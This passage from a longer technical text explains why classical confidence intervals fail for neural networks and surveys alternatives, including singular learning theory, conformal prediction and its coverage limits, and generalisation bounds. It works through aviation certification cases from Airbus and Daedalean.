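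They then used a wave-like function that no small network reproduces exactly. With 200 points, their selection procedure gave four hidden units and the interval was accurate. With 30 points it gave two, which was too few. The fitted network was nearly flat across half of the input range and missed the waves, yet its interval was narrow there, because a flat stretch of output hardly changes when most of the parameters change. The formula for the interval estimates how much the fit would vary with new noise, and assumes that the network can represent the true function. The same failure occurred in the earlier linear example, where a straight line missed a bend in the data.

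The method also requires training to find the lowest possible error on the data. Since training can stop at a higher error, Rivals and Personnaz trained each network several times from different starting weights and kept the result with the lowest error.

The American econometrician Halbert White removed one of these requirements in 1989. In his large-sample theory the network doesn't have to contain the true function. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest risk for a network of the chosen size. As the number of independent cases n grows, √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

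A⁻¹BA⁻¹

A is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ*, and B is the covariance matrix of the first derivatives of the error on a single case. If the network can represent the true function and the noise has equal variance everywhere, this reduces to the tangent formula. If the network can't represent the true function, the interval is for the output of the best network of that size, which may be some way from the true value. White's result also requires θ* to be unique, at least locally, and A to be invertible.

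The weights are not unique, because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. Hwang and Ding, in *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks* (1997), showed that these duplicates don't matter for prediction. An interval for a single weight makes little sense when several weight sets give the same function, but all of them give the same output at x₀, and the tangent approximation works near each of them. Hwang and Ding derived prediction intervals that are valid for large samples and applied them to forecasting electricity demand. Their result requires the network to have exactly enough hidden units to represent the true function.

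### What one spare unit does

A network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = a tanh(bx), shows why a spare unit is so damaging. Suppose the true function is zero, so that the data are pure noise. The network equals the true function whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The correct parameters therefore form two crossing lines in the (a, b) plane, and no amount of data will single out one point on them.

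The tangent formula needs the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter:

∂f/∂a = tanh(bx)

∂f/∂b = a x (1 − tanh²(bx))

At a = 0 the second derivative is zero for every input x, so the table Z has a column of zeros. Z′Z then has a row and a column of zeros, so its determinant is zero and (Z′Z)⁻¹ does not exist. The same happens to White's matrix A and to the information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about each parameter.

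In practice a computer may return an interval anyway. Because of the noise, the fitted a is small but not exactly zero, so the column's entries are tiny rather than zero and the matrix has an inverse. Multiplying a column of Z and the matching entry of z₀ by the same nonzero number leaves the interval unchanged, so the formula counts the tiny column as a full parameter. But the tangent approximation is poor here. If a is 0.01, lowering it by 0.02 makes it negative and turns the network's curve upside down.

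The usual tests of whether the hidden unit improves the fit by more than chance would also fail. In standard theory, the improvement divided by the noise variance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. If b had been fixed in advance, there would be one degree of freedom. But training picks the b with the largest improvement, so the result is the maximum of many related chi-squared variables. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero and the noise variance is known, a 5% test with one degree of freedom gives a false alarm in roughly 8% of large samples. With two degrees of freedom, the number of parameters, it gives a false alarm in fewer than 3%. In larger networks, the gap between the actual false alarm rate and 5% depends on the architecture and the inputs.

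The same thing happens whenever a network has one more unit than it needs, not only when the true function is zero. Rivals and Personnaz therefore check each trained network for redundant parameters. They compute the condition number of Z, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and reject the network if this ratio is far above 10⁸. For the wave-like function, the condition number was 10¹¹ with seven hidden units and 200 points, and 10¹⁵ with five hidden units and 30 points. This remedy is sensible for a network with a dozen parameters, but it rejects any network larger than the data require, and developers of modern networks make them large on purpose.

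### More parameters than data, and training that stops early

If a network has more parameters (q) than there are cases in the data (n), the formula fails regardless of the true function. Z has n rows and q columns, so its rank cannot exceed n. Z′Z is a q × q matrix whose rank also cannot exceed n, so it has no inverse. The noise estimate also fails, because it is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − q, which is negative. If the network passes through every data point, the residuals are also zero.

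Developers often stop training before the training error reaches its minimum (early stopping) or penalize large weights (weight decay), because either tends to improve accuracy on new cases. Both methods move the fit away from the least-squares solution that the theory describes. Rivals and Personnaz point out that the resulting bias makes the intervals questionable.

For a normally distributed estimate, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, and 48% of the time if it equals two. More data can lower the coverage further, because the standard error shrinks and the bias may not. A network can therefore become more accurate while its interval becomes less trustworthy.

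### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has worked since the 1990s on a theory of models whose information matrix has no inverse. His singular learning theory replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how much of the parameter space fits the data almost as well as the best point.

In an identifiable model with d parameters, the volume of parameter space where the excess risk is below a small ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2). In a singular model it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, possibly multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The learning coefficient λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. For example, if two identifiable parameters a and b give an excess risk of a² + b², the excess is below 0.0001 on 0.008% of the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. For the one-unit network and a true function of zero, the excess risk for small weights is roughly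 proportional to a²b², and a²b² is below 0.0001 on 5.6% of the square. The learning coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for the identifiable model.

Watanabe proved that λ also determines how well such a model performs in Bayesian prediction, which averages the outputs of all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. If the model contains the true distribution, the expected excess risk after n cases, measured in log loss, is about λ/n. For an identifiable model, it is about d/(2n). Applying d/(2n) to the one-unit network therefore overstates its excess risk by a factor of two, and the factor can be much greater for large networks. This helps explain how a network with many redundant parameters can predict well.

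Singular learning theory doesn't yet provide a confidence interval for a trained network's predictions. λ depends on the true function, which is unknown, and mathematicians have exact values only for fairly simple architectures. The theorem also assumes a fixed model and ever more data, while large networks often have more parameters than cases. It applies to a Bayesian average over weights, but training produces a single set of weights. Researchers can estimate a local version of λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, but this estimate doesn't bound the network's error. Even an exact value of λ would give only the average error over all inputs, not the likely error on a particular one.

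### Inference about the function instead of the weights

Hwang and Ding's observation that many sets of weights can give the same function suggests a way around the problem. A statistician can treat the function as the unknown and ignore the weights. Several positive results for networks do this.

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, ask whether an input, such as the size of a house in a model of house prices, affects the outcome. They take the derivative of the fitted network with respect to that input, square it, and average it over the data. If the input is irrelevant, the true value of this average is zero. They prove that the estimate, after suitable scaling, has a known limiting distribution. Under mild further assumptions, this distribution is a mixture of chi-squared distributions. An analyst can therefore test whether the input matters without retraining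 the network.

Horel and Giesecke restrict their proof to networks with one hidden layer, because the best available bounds on the complexity of deeper networks don't meet one of the proof's requirements. The number of hidden units must grow with the amount of data at a controlled rate, and the weights must stay within fixed limits. The true function must be smooth, and the more inputs it has, the more of its derivatives must be bounded. Training must also come close to the optimum.

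A flexible function takes more data to estimate accurately than a linear one. In their theorem, the network's error shrinks in proportion to (n / log n)^(−(d + 1)/(2(2d + 1))), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of inputs. With eight inputs the exponent is about −0.26, compared with −0.5 for a linear model. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes almost 14 times as much data instead of 4 times. The test also covers less than a regulator would want to know, since an input can be highly significant in a network that predicts badly.

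Very wide networks offer another route. In the 1990s Radford Neal considered a network with one hidden layer and random weights, scaled so that the output stays finite as the layer grows. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution. The outputs at several inputs are jointly normal, with covariances k(x, x′) that depend on the architecture. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. If the data contain normal noise with variance σ², Bayesian updating gives the exact mean and variance of the function at a new input:

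mean = k₀′(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀′(K + σ²I)⁻¹k₀

K contains the covariances between the training inputs, k₀ those between the new input and the training inputs, and y the observed outcomes. I is the identity matrix. No weights appear, so redundant weights cause no problems, and the number of parameters may be infinite. Later work found a limit in which the weights of a very wide network hardly change during training, so the tangent approximation becomes exact.

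This interval is the closest equivalent to the linear interval for neural networks, but it assumes infinite width and treats the true function as a random draw from the distribution of untrained networks. The 95% coverage is an average over all functions in that distribution, so the coverage for one particular function may be higher or lower. Practical networks have layers of finite width, and their internal derivatives usually change a good deal during training. Many researchers think this change is one reason deep networks work so well.

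### A test of modern intervals

*Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (Meng and Li, 2025) provides confidence intervals for deep networks and tests their coverage. These intervals are for the expected outcome for a given input, such as the probability that an intensive-care patient will need readmission. Conformal prediction instead provides an interval for the outcome itself, without any model of the errors.

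The method trains many networks, each on a random subsample of the data, and averages their outputs. To estimate the variance, it compares the networks trained on each case with those that weren't. If including one case noticeably changes the prediction, the prediction depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. Adding up the squares of these influences gives a variance, which Meng and Li then correct for the limited number of subsamples. In one experiment with 700 cases, the correction reduced the standard error from 0.40 to 0.31, which matched the actual spread over repeated data sets.

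The simulations used yes-or-no outcomes and counts, with 400 or 700 cases and ten input variables. For each data set, 1,400 networks were trained. Every experiment was repeated 300 times, and coverage was measured at 80 test inputs. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 92.9% and 94.6% of the time with the largest subsamples, but coverage fell as low as 88.6% with the smallest.

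These results are better than one would expect from the classical theory. Each network had about 9,700 parameters, and the largest subsamples from 400 cases contained only about 220, so Z′Z would have had no inverse. Meng and Li avoid this problem by making assumptions about the function and the training. The true function must be a composition of smooth functions, and the network must have a limited number of non-zero weights. In the experiments, weight decay and random deactivation of units during training take the place of this limit on the weights. Training must end close to the global optimum, and each case must retain enough influence on the fit. The bias at the chosen input must also be at most a constant times the error of the best network available. Meng and Li acknowledge that some of these conditions may appear strong, and they don't claim that ordinary training meets the optimisation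 condition.

The simulated function, x₁ + 0.25x₂² + 0.1 arctan(0.5x₃ − 0.3), was also an easy one. For the yes-or-no outcomes, a conventional logistic regression with a single squared term would nearly reproduce it. The confidence intervals from a deeper, narrower network covered the function only between 86.1% and 93.4% of the time. The network's variance estimates were still accurate, and Meng and Li attribute the shortfall to bias. These figures are averages over the 80 test inputs, so coverage at some inputs must have been lower.

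A real application used records of 2,632 intensive-care patients at one hospital. The neural network's intervals for the probability of readmission were 0.123 wide on average, compared with 0.225 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The two models were equally good at ranking patients by risk. Nobody can check whether the narrower intervals contain the true probabilities as often as they should, because the records show only which patients were readmitted.

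### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Developers more often use simpler methods. A common one is to train an ensemble, a handful of networks that start from different random weights, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The bootstrap retrains the network on data sets drawn with replacement from the original one. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and updates it with the data. Exact updating takes far too much computation for all but very small networks, so developers use approximations.

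Meng and Li included all of them in their simulations. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with the average width in brackets.

| Method | Yes/no outcome, 400 cases | Yes/no outcome, 700 cases | Counts, 400 cases | Counts, 700 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 97.8% (0.68) | 65.7% (0.31) | 86.3% (1.55) | 73.2% (0.92) |
| Ensemble | 95.5% (0.59) | 96.8% (0.41) | 96.0% (1.33) | 97.9% (1.06) |
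| Bootstrap | 95.4% (0.57) | 96.7% (0.40) | 95.3% (1.28) | 97.1% (1.03) |
| Subsampling method of Meng and Li | 94.6% (0.39) | 92.9% (0.26) | 94.3% (1.02) | 94.5% (0.72) |

The Bayesian network got worse with more data. For yes-or-no outcomes, its intervals shrank by more than half between 400 and 700 cases, but its average error did not shrink. Meng and Li found the network very sensitive to tuning, so a specialist might have got better results. That would not help a regulator much, because in practice nobody knows the true function and so nobody can tune the coverage to 95%.

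Coverage for ensembles and the bootstrap was never below 95%. Their intervals were wider than those of the subsampling method, but for a safety claim it is better for intervals to be too wide than too narrow. However, the test used only one smooth function, and the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. Disagreement between networks also cannot reveal an error they all make. Heskes, who proposed bootstrap intervals for networks in the 1990s, assumed that the ensemble was more or less unbiased, but then admitted that "neural networks are biased estimators". His example was a sharp peak in the data, which networks trained on limited data tend to smooth out. They would all underestimate the peak, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction was accurate.

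A Bayesian might address this problem with a well-chosen prior distribution. For small models and large data sets, the choice hardly matters because the data eventually outweigh the prior. Scorzato points out that the standard theorems behind this result don't apply when there are about as many parameters as data points. Extensions to larger models assume that most parameters are close to zero, and the result then depends on how the analyst chose to parameterize the model. He also observes that new models are usually much easier to produce than new data, so there may never be enough data to outweigh the prior.

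### Noisy inputs

Engineers sometimes calculate the distribution of a network's outputs when its inputs are noisy, which is easy to mistake for an error distribution. If a temperature sensor has a standard error of 0.5 degrees and the network's output rises by 4 for each degree, the output has a standard error of about 2. For a strongly curved network, an engineer can draw thousands of noisy inputs and record the outputs. Engineers don't need a theory of the weights for this, because the weights are fixed and they take the derivative with respect to the input.

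The result shows how much sensor noise affects the output, but not whether the output is right. A network that returned 7 for every input would have no spread and could be wrong every time. Errors in the training inputs, by contrast, distort the fit itself. Boggs and Donaldson study models that treat each of these errors as an additional unknown. More cases help to estimate the parameters but reveal nothing more about the error in any one input.

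### The assumptions behind an interval

All these intervals depend on assumptions, as the linear one does, but Scorzato argues that networks need far more of them. He defines an assumption as anything, apart from the training data, that someone would need to know to reproduce the model's predictions. For logistic regression, the assumptions are essentially the list of inputs, since the data determine the best weights uniquely. A network's predictions can also depend on its starting weights and on details of the training. Researchers have not found simple rules under which these factors stop mattering, so Scorzato counts the starting weights among the assumptions.

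A standard error from the tangent formula assumes that the true parameters are close to the fitted ones. Further training may move the parameters to a region where the earlier analysis no longer applies. Training a second network to flag the first one's doubtful predictions doesn't solve this problem, since the developer then has to trust both networks.

For many tasks no simpler model exists, so Scorzato doesn't conclude that people should avoid neural networks. Some of the assumptions he lists can also be tested. An ensemble varies the starting weights, so the spread of its predictions shows how much those weights affect a given prediction. But if every training image of a cow shows grass, every member may learn to recognise the grass, and they will then agree about a cow on a beach even if they are wrong.

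## Conformal prediction: a guarantee without an error model

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the errors that a finished model makes on fresh cases. It assumes only that future cases come from the same source as those cases, and needs none of the assumptions behind the intervals in the previous section. The interval has a proven coverage even if the network is badly trained, although it will then be wide.

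### The algorithm

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep n other cases aside as a calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a score that measures how wrong the model is about it. For numerical predictions, the usual score is the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value.
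3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the share of misses the user will accept. Call this score q.
4. For each new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

For example, a hospital might use 99 patients to calibrate a network that predicts how many days patients will stay. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3.2 days and the network predicts 6 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 2.8 to 9.2 days. With very few calibration cases, k exceeds n and the interval is infinite. A finite interval needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%.

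The method also works for classification. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label as the score. The output is a list of every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.85, the list contains every label the network gives at least 15%, so an ambiguous image usually gets a longer list than a clear one. The network's probabilities may be far too confident, but the calibration step corrects for this on average.

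The basic version for numbers gives every interval the same width. To vary the width, a developer can divide each error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that input, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and multiply q by the estimate for the new input. A bad estimate doesn't affect the overall coverage, but it makes the intervals wide for the wrong inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are pure noise, where the output is a random set of labels just large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time.

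### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite list, but video frames from ten drives followed by a frame from an eleventh are not.

The model was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration cases, so it treats them and the new case alike, and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is at most q, which happens exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. The probability of this is

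k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the hospital example, the coverage is 90/100. Ties can only increase it. Without ties, it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

Redundant weights, early stopping and a poor optimum all caused trouble for the tangent formula, but they don't affect this argument. The argument does require that the calibration cases be kept out of the training data. A network that has memorised them makes almost no errors on them, so the new case's score will probably be larger than all of theirs.

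### The exact distribution of the coverage

The 90% is the average coverage over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Coverage with that set may be higher or lower than 90%, and the distribution of coverage across sets is known exactly if the cases are independent and the scores are continuous.

Let F(s) be the share of the population with a score of at most s. The coverage achieved by a given calibration set is then F(q). Whatever the shape of F, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) for the calibration scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. F(q) is the k-th smallest of them, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution:

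coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The formula does not include the model or the distribution of its errors. Vovk (2012) first derived the result, in terms of binomial probabilities, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). The coverage lies between 88.1% and 91.8% in 95% of draws. With 100 cases the range is 83.6% to 95.1%, and with 10,000 it is 89.4% to 90.6%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports coverage in line with the exact distribution for object detectors on three image collections.

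The guarantee of conformal prediction is exact for finite samples, like that of the linear prediction interval, and it holds for a network of any size. It is the clearest counterexample to the view that non-linear models have no distribution theory.

It can also supply a complete performance claim. With the 901st score, coverage is slightly below 90% in about 48% of draws, so a developer cannot claim coverage of at least 90% with any confidence. With the 916th score, the chance of falling below 90% is under 5%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the intervals miss fewer than 10% of cases from this population. In the first section, the developer chose a tolerance and used a binomial count to find a limit on the error rate. The same calculation in reverse gives the tolerance for a chosen error rate.

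### Coverage for each individual input

Like the binomial count, the guarantee applies only to the average over the whole population. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25. If these patients are few enough and the intervals for older patients are right slightly more than 95% of the time, the overall coverage can still be 95%.

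Earlier work had proved that, with continuous inputs, any method that guarantees coverage at every individual input for every possible distribution must produce intervals that are infinitely wide on average. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that can be defined by the inputs and makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to make the intervals wide enough to miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss then falls in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution.

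The proof considers the 10% of patients whose outcomes are most surprising given their inputs. In a huge finite pool of patients, no two of whom have exactly the same age, weight and blood values, a list of inputs is enough to pick out this group, even though it was chosen by outcome. The guarantee covers groups defined by inputs and must hold for every population, including this pool, so the intervals must contain the true values for 95% of the surprising patients.

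A small sample from a large enough pool almost never includes the same patient twice, and without repeats no method can tell it from a sample of the real population. The intervals must therefore also cover 95% of the surprising patients in the real population, which they can do only by extending far into the tails.

How much this widens the intervals depends on the errors. If they are normally distributed with equal variance everywhere, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. Protecting every group of 10% requires 2.81, which may be acceptable, and protecting every group of 1% requires 3.48. The increase is larger if extreme errors are more frequent. The crude method also needs more data, at least 199 calibration cases for groups of 10% and 1,999 for groups of 1%. With fewer cases, its intervals are infinite.

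A developer who doesn't want to make the linear interval's assumptions can name the important groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The guarantee then holds within each group, but coverage can vary widely when a group has few calibration cases. With 30 cases and a 90% target, a group's coverage lies between about 78% and 98% in 95% of draws. Barber and colleagues also show that useful intervals are possible for simple families of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, if there are far more calibration cases than input variables.

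### Judging a model or the algorithm that produced it

The claims so far have been about one finished model, but developers often want to make claims about the training algorithm. A company that retrains its network every month would like approval for the whole procedure, and a researcher who proposes a new method wants to show that it will work on other people's data.

Luo and Barber (2024) show in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* how different a claim about a trained model is from a claim about the algorithm that produced it. An algorithm's risk is the average risk of the models it would produce over all the training sets of size n it might have received. Fresh test cases are enough to estimate one model's risk, but each training set of n cases yields only one of the models in that average.

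They consider black-box tests, which may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or simulated data, but may not examine its code. Cross-validation is one such test. The test must wrongly approve a bad algorithm with a probability of at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data. Luo and Barber then prove an upper limit on the chance of approving a good one. With N cases available, the limit is roughly

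α · (1 + (τ − R) / (Rmax − τ))^(N/n)

where R is the algorithm's true risk, τ is the level it has to beat, and Rmax is the highest risk any model could have on these data. In one of their examples, an algorithm has to do better than guessing on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, and there is only one more case than a single training set requires. At α = 5%, even a perfect algorithm passes only about 10% of the time.

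A simple test comes close to this limit. The developer divides the data into batches of n + 1 cases, trains a model on n cases from each batch, tests it on the remaining case, and counts the errors. The binomial formula then applies, with training runs in place of test cases. To show with 95% confidence that an algorithm's error rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 runs without an error. If each training set has 10,000 cases, that takes about 590,000 cases. Showing the same for one finished model takes 10,000 training cases and 59 test cases, again without an error.

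Luo and Barber found that it doesn't help to assume the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training case hardly changes the result, unless it is so stable that every training set gives a model with nearly the same risk. In that case, testing one model is enough. Their limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every algorithm, so someone who understands a particular algorithm mathematically may do better. Nobody yet understands large networks that well, so approving the training procedure once can't easily replace testing each retrained model.

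A developer whose network errs too often has a related question. Would a better setting of the weights solve the problem, or is the design itself inadequate? To show that the design is inadequate, the developer would have to prove that even its best possible model has a risk above zero. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, show that data alone often cannot settle this. If a class of models can fit any N data points perfectly, the chance that a valid method finds a positive lower limit on the risk of the best model from n data points is at most

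α + n² / (2N)

With 1,000 data points, a class that can fit 10 million points, and α = 5%, this is 10%. A method that ignored the data and declared the class inadequate at random 5% of the time would be equally valid. The argument again uses a large pool of points. In a pool of 10 million, 1,000 random draws rarely include the same point twice, and the class contains a model that fits the whole pool perfectly.

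If the class cannot fit all n points, a positive limit is always available. If it can, whether a useful limit is possible depends on the kind of model. For piecewise-constant models, such as decision trees, it is sometimes possible. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, it is impossible when there are far more input variables than data points. The difficulty therefore comes from the flexibility of the class, so it can arise with linear models too, but it doesn't affect the test of a finished model.

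### Correcting for distribution shift

Exchangeability fails if the new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases. For example, a network that predicts braking distances might be calibrated on landings, 90% of them on dry runways and 10% on wet ones. If its intervals cover 95% of the dry landings and 45% of the wet ones, the overall coverage is 90%. At an airport where half the landings are on wet runways, coverage drops to 70%.

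Angelopoulos and colleagues treat corrections for such shifts as weighted forms of conformal prediction. Each calibration case is weighted by how common its kind of input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Here the weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for a dry runway and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a wet one. With these weights, q changes from the k-th smallest score to the score at which the weights, added in order from the smallest score, reach 90% of their total. The total includes the new case's weight, and the new case is treated as having an infinite score.

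This restores the 90% average, but only if the developer knows the weights and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If wet runways have become more slippery since calibration, weighting can't correct for that. The new inputs must also have occurred in the old population. If a new make of MRI scanner produces images unlike any of the old ones, no weighting of the old images can represent it. In practice, developers usually have to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can reduce the coverage. Large weights also make the calibration data less informative. In the runway example, 1,000 weighted cases provide only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

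Another correction applies when the labels change in frequency, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same as before in patients who have it. The developer needs to know the new frequencies. For gradual drift, a system can widen its intervals after misses and narrow them after successes. This can keep the long-run share of intervals that contain the true answer near the target, but only if the true answers arrive soon after the predictions, and there may be many misses before the intervals are wide enough.

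### Braking distances at Airbus

Airbus researchers have used a closely related method, as Ducoffe reported in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (2022). Physical models that predict an aircraft's braking distance can be too slow and too large for on-board computers, so the team trained small neural networks as surrogates, which are fast approximations of a reference model that the authorities have already validated. An overestimate of the braking distance is inconvenient, but an underestimate could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

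The team used 544,000 cases for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. Two networks trained with conventional measures of error were accurate on average but underestimated the distance in 53% and 55% of test cases. To correct this, the team found the largest underestimate in the calibration set and added it to every prediction. After this shift, the estimated rate of underestimates on the test set was at most 1 in 100,000.

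The formal guarantee is weaker, with underestimates in no more than 4 in 10,000 cases. It comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed proportion is likely to be from the true one. The team chose the shift after seeing the calibration errors, so they extended the inequality to cover all possible shifts at once. The chance of drawing a calibration set misleading enough to make the guarantee fail is at most one in a billion, a figure that is easy to mistake for the rate of underestimates.

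The rank argument would have given a better limit. The shift equals the largest of n independent calibration errors, so the chance that the true rate of underestimates exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to one in a billion with n = 181,000 gives ε of about 1.1 in 10,000.

The shift raised the mean squared error from between 5.3 and 5.7 to between 94 and 142, so the typical error became roughly four to five times as large. The lowest error after the shift came from a network that the team had trained to keep the eventual shift small.

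The guarantee also depends on where the test inputs come from. Ducoffe points out that they may follow the distribution of real data or one that the engineers choose, such as a uniform distribution over the operating domain. Ducoffe adds that certification authorities want this domain to be larger than actual operations. A uniform sample may then contain few of the conditions that pilots meet most often. If all the underestimates occur in conditions that are 100 times as common in real landings as in the sample, the real rate could be as high as 4% when the guaranteed rate is 4 in 10,000.

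## A network that finds runways: generalisation bounds in aircraft certification

Error counts and conformal prediction both need labelled cases that were not used in training, and a developer may have few to spare. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how far a model's risk can exceed its error on a sample. Some bounds use the training data as the sample, so they need no extra cases.

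Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, explored with two regulators whether such theorems could help to certify neural networks for aircraft. It produced two reports with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), both called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The first appeared in March 2020 and used a camera-based landing system as its example. The second, CoDANN II, came from a project that ended in 2021 and concerned a network that spots other aircraft; the current edition is dated 2024 (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues). Daedalean then studied the landing system in more detail with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

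### The landing system

A camera on the aircraft takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A first network looks for runways, and the software cuts out a square of 128 × 128 pixels around the chosen runway. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline in the square, such as the position of its near end and the point where its two edges would meet. Conventional software combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate where the aircraft is. A Kalman filter then smooths the result by weighing each new measurement against a prediction from the aircraft's motion. The system outputs the aircraft's deviation from the correct glide path, for a pilot's display or an autopilot.

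The operating domain covers marked hard runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, in daylight with visibility of at least 4 km. Daedalean collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. A trained person takes about 20 seconds to label each image. The company added over 30,000 synthetic images, and altered copies brought the training set to about 100 million images.

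The team set aside several validation sets of about 2,000 images each to check the extractor. One contains random frames, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so good results on it mean little. Others contain whole approaches, or runways that are absent from the training data. The team had no test set because the system was still in design and a suitable test set would have cost too much.

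The extractor gives a standard deviation with each estimate, and the error measure is the actual error divided by that standard deviation. The standard deviations must be realistic because the filter uses them to weight each frame. But a network that doubled both its errors and its standard deviations would have the same measured error, so accuracy in degrees or metres needs a separate check.

In March 2021 the team flew eighteen approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. The system mostly worked well, including at an airport that was new to it. On two approaches there, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. Even if all eighteen approaches had been perfect, the binomial calculation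 would have given a 95% upper confidence limit of 15% on the failure rate.

### From training error to failure rate

Balduzzi and colleagues classify undetected wrong guidance during an autonomous landing as catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. Certification guidance for airliners requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. The limits for small aircraft are looser, but still far too strict for anyone to demonstrate compliance with test landings alone.

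A generalisation bound was supposed to supply part of the missing evidence. It has the form

P(risk − sample error < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate and δ is the chance of having drawn an unlucky sample. (δ is not a failure rate in flight.) Engineers would first work out how large the network's errors may be if the whole system is to meet its requirement. They would then measure the error on the sample, add ε, and check that the total is small enough. Finally, they would feed the network's error distribution into a simulation of the filter and into a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of the components.

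The last step can turn a modest limit on the error rate for single frames into a very low failure rate for the system. Suppose the first network misses a visible runway in 10% of frames, and the tracking software loses the runway after five misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that, if misses are independent, the chance of losing the runway at some point in five minutes is 1.6%. If it takes ten misses in a row, the chance drops to about 1 in 6 million.

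The figure of 1 in 6 million for ten misses in a row assumes that the misses are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors stay correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. If the first network's misses are correlated for as long, ten in a row can have a single cause, such as glare from a low sun, and will be far more common than that. They say that a complete assessment would have to include these correlations.

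### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound

For a model fixed in advance, any random sample works as a test set. The training data doesn't work as one for a trained model, because training picks a model that does well on that data. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got round this problem by proving a limit on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its expected error on new data. The limit holds at once for every model that training could have picked.

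There are usually infinitely many of these models, but on a finite set of cases with yes-or-no answers they can produce only finitely many patterns of answers. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of cases on which the models can produce every possible pattern. For example, a straight line can divide three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but it cannot divide any four points in the plane in all sixteen, so d is 3. With n cases, where n is at least d, the number of patterns is at most (en/d)ᵈ. For large n this is much smaller than 2ⁿ, the number of all possible patterns.

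The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so it counts patterns on 2n cases. For any one pattern, the chance that the error rates in the two samples differ widely shrinks exponentially with n. Adding up these chances over all patterns gives

P(for some model, risk − sample error > ε) ≤ 4 (2en/d)ᵈ e^(−nε²/8)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the bound at 95% confidence:

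risk ≤ sample error + √( (8/n) (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/0.05)) )

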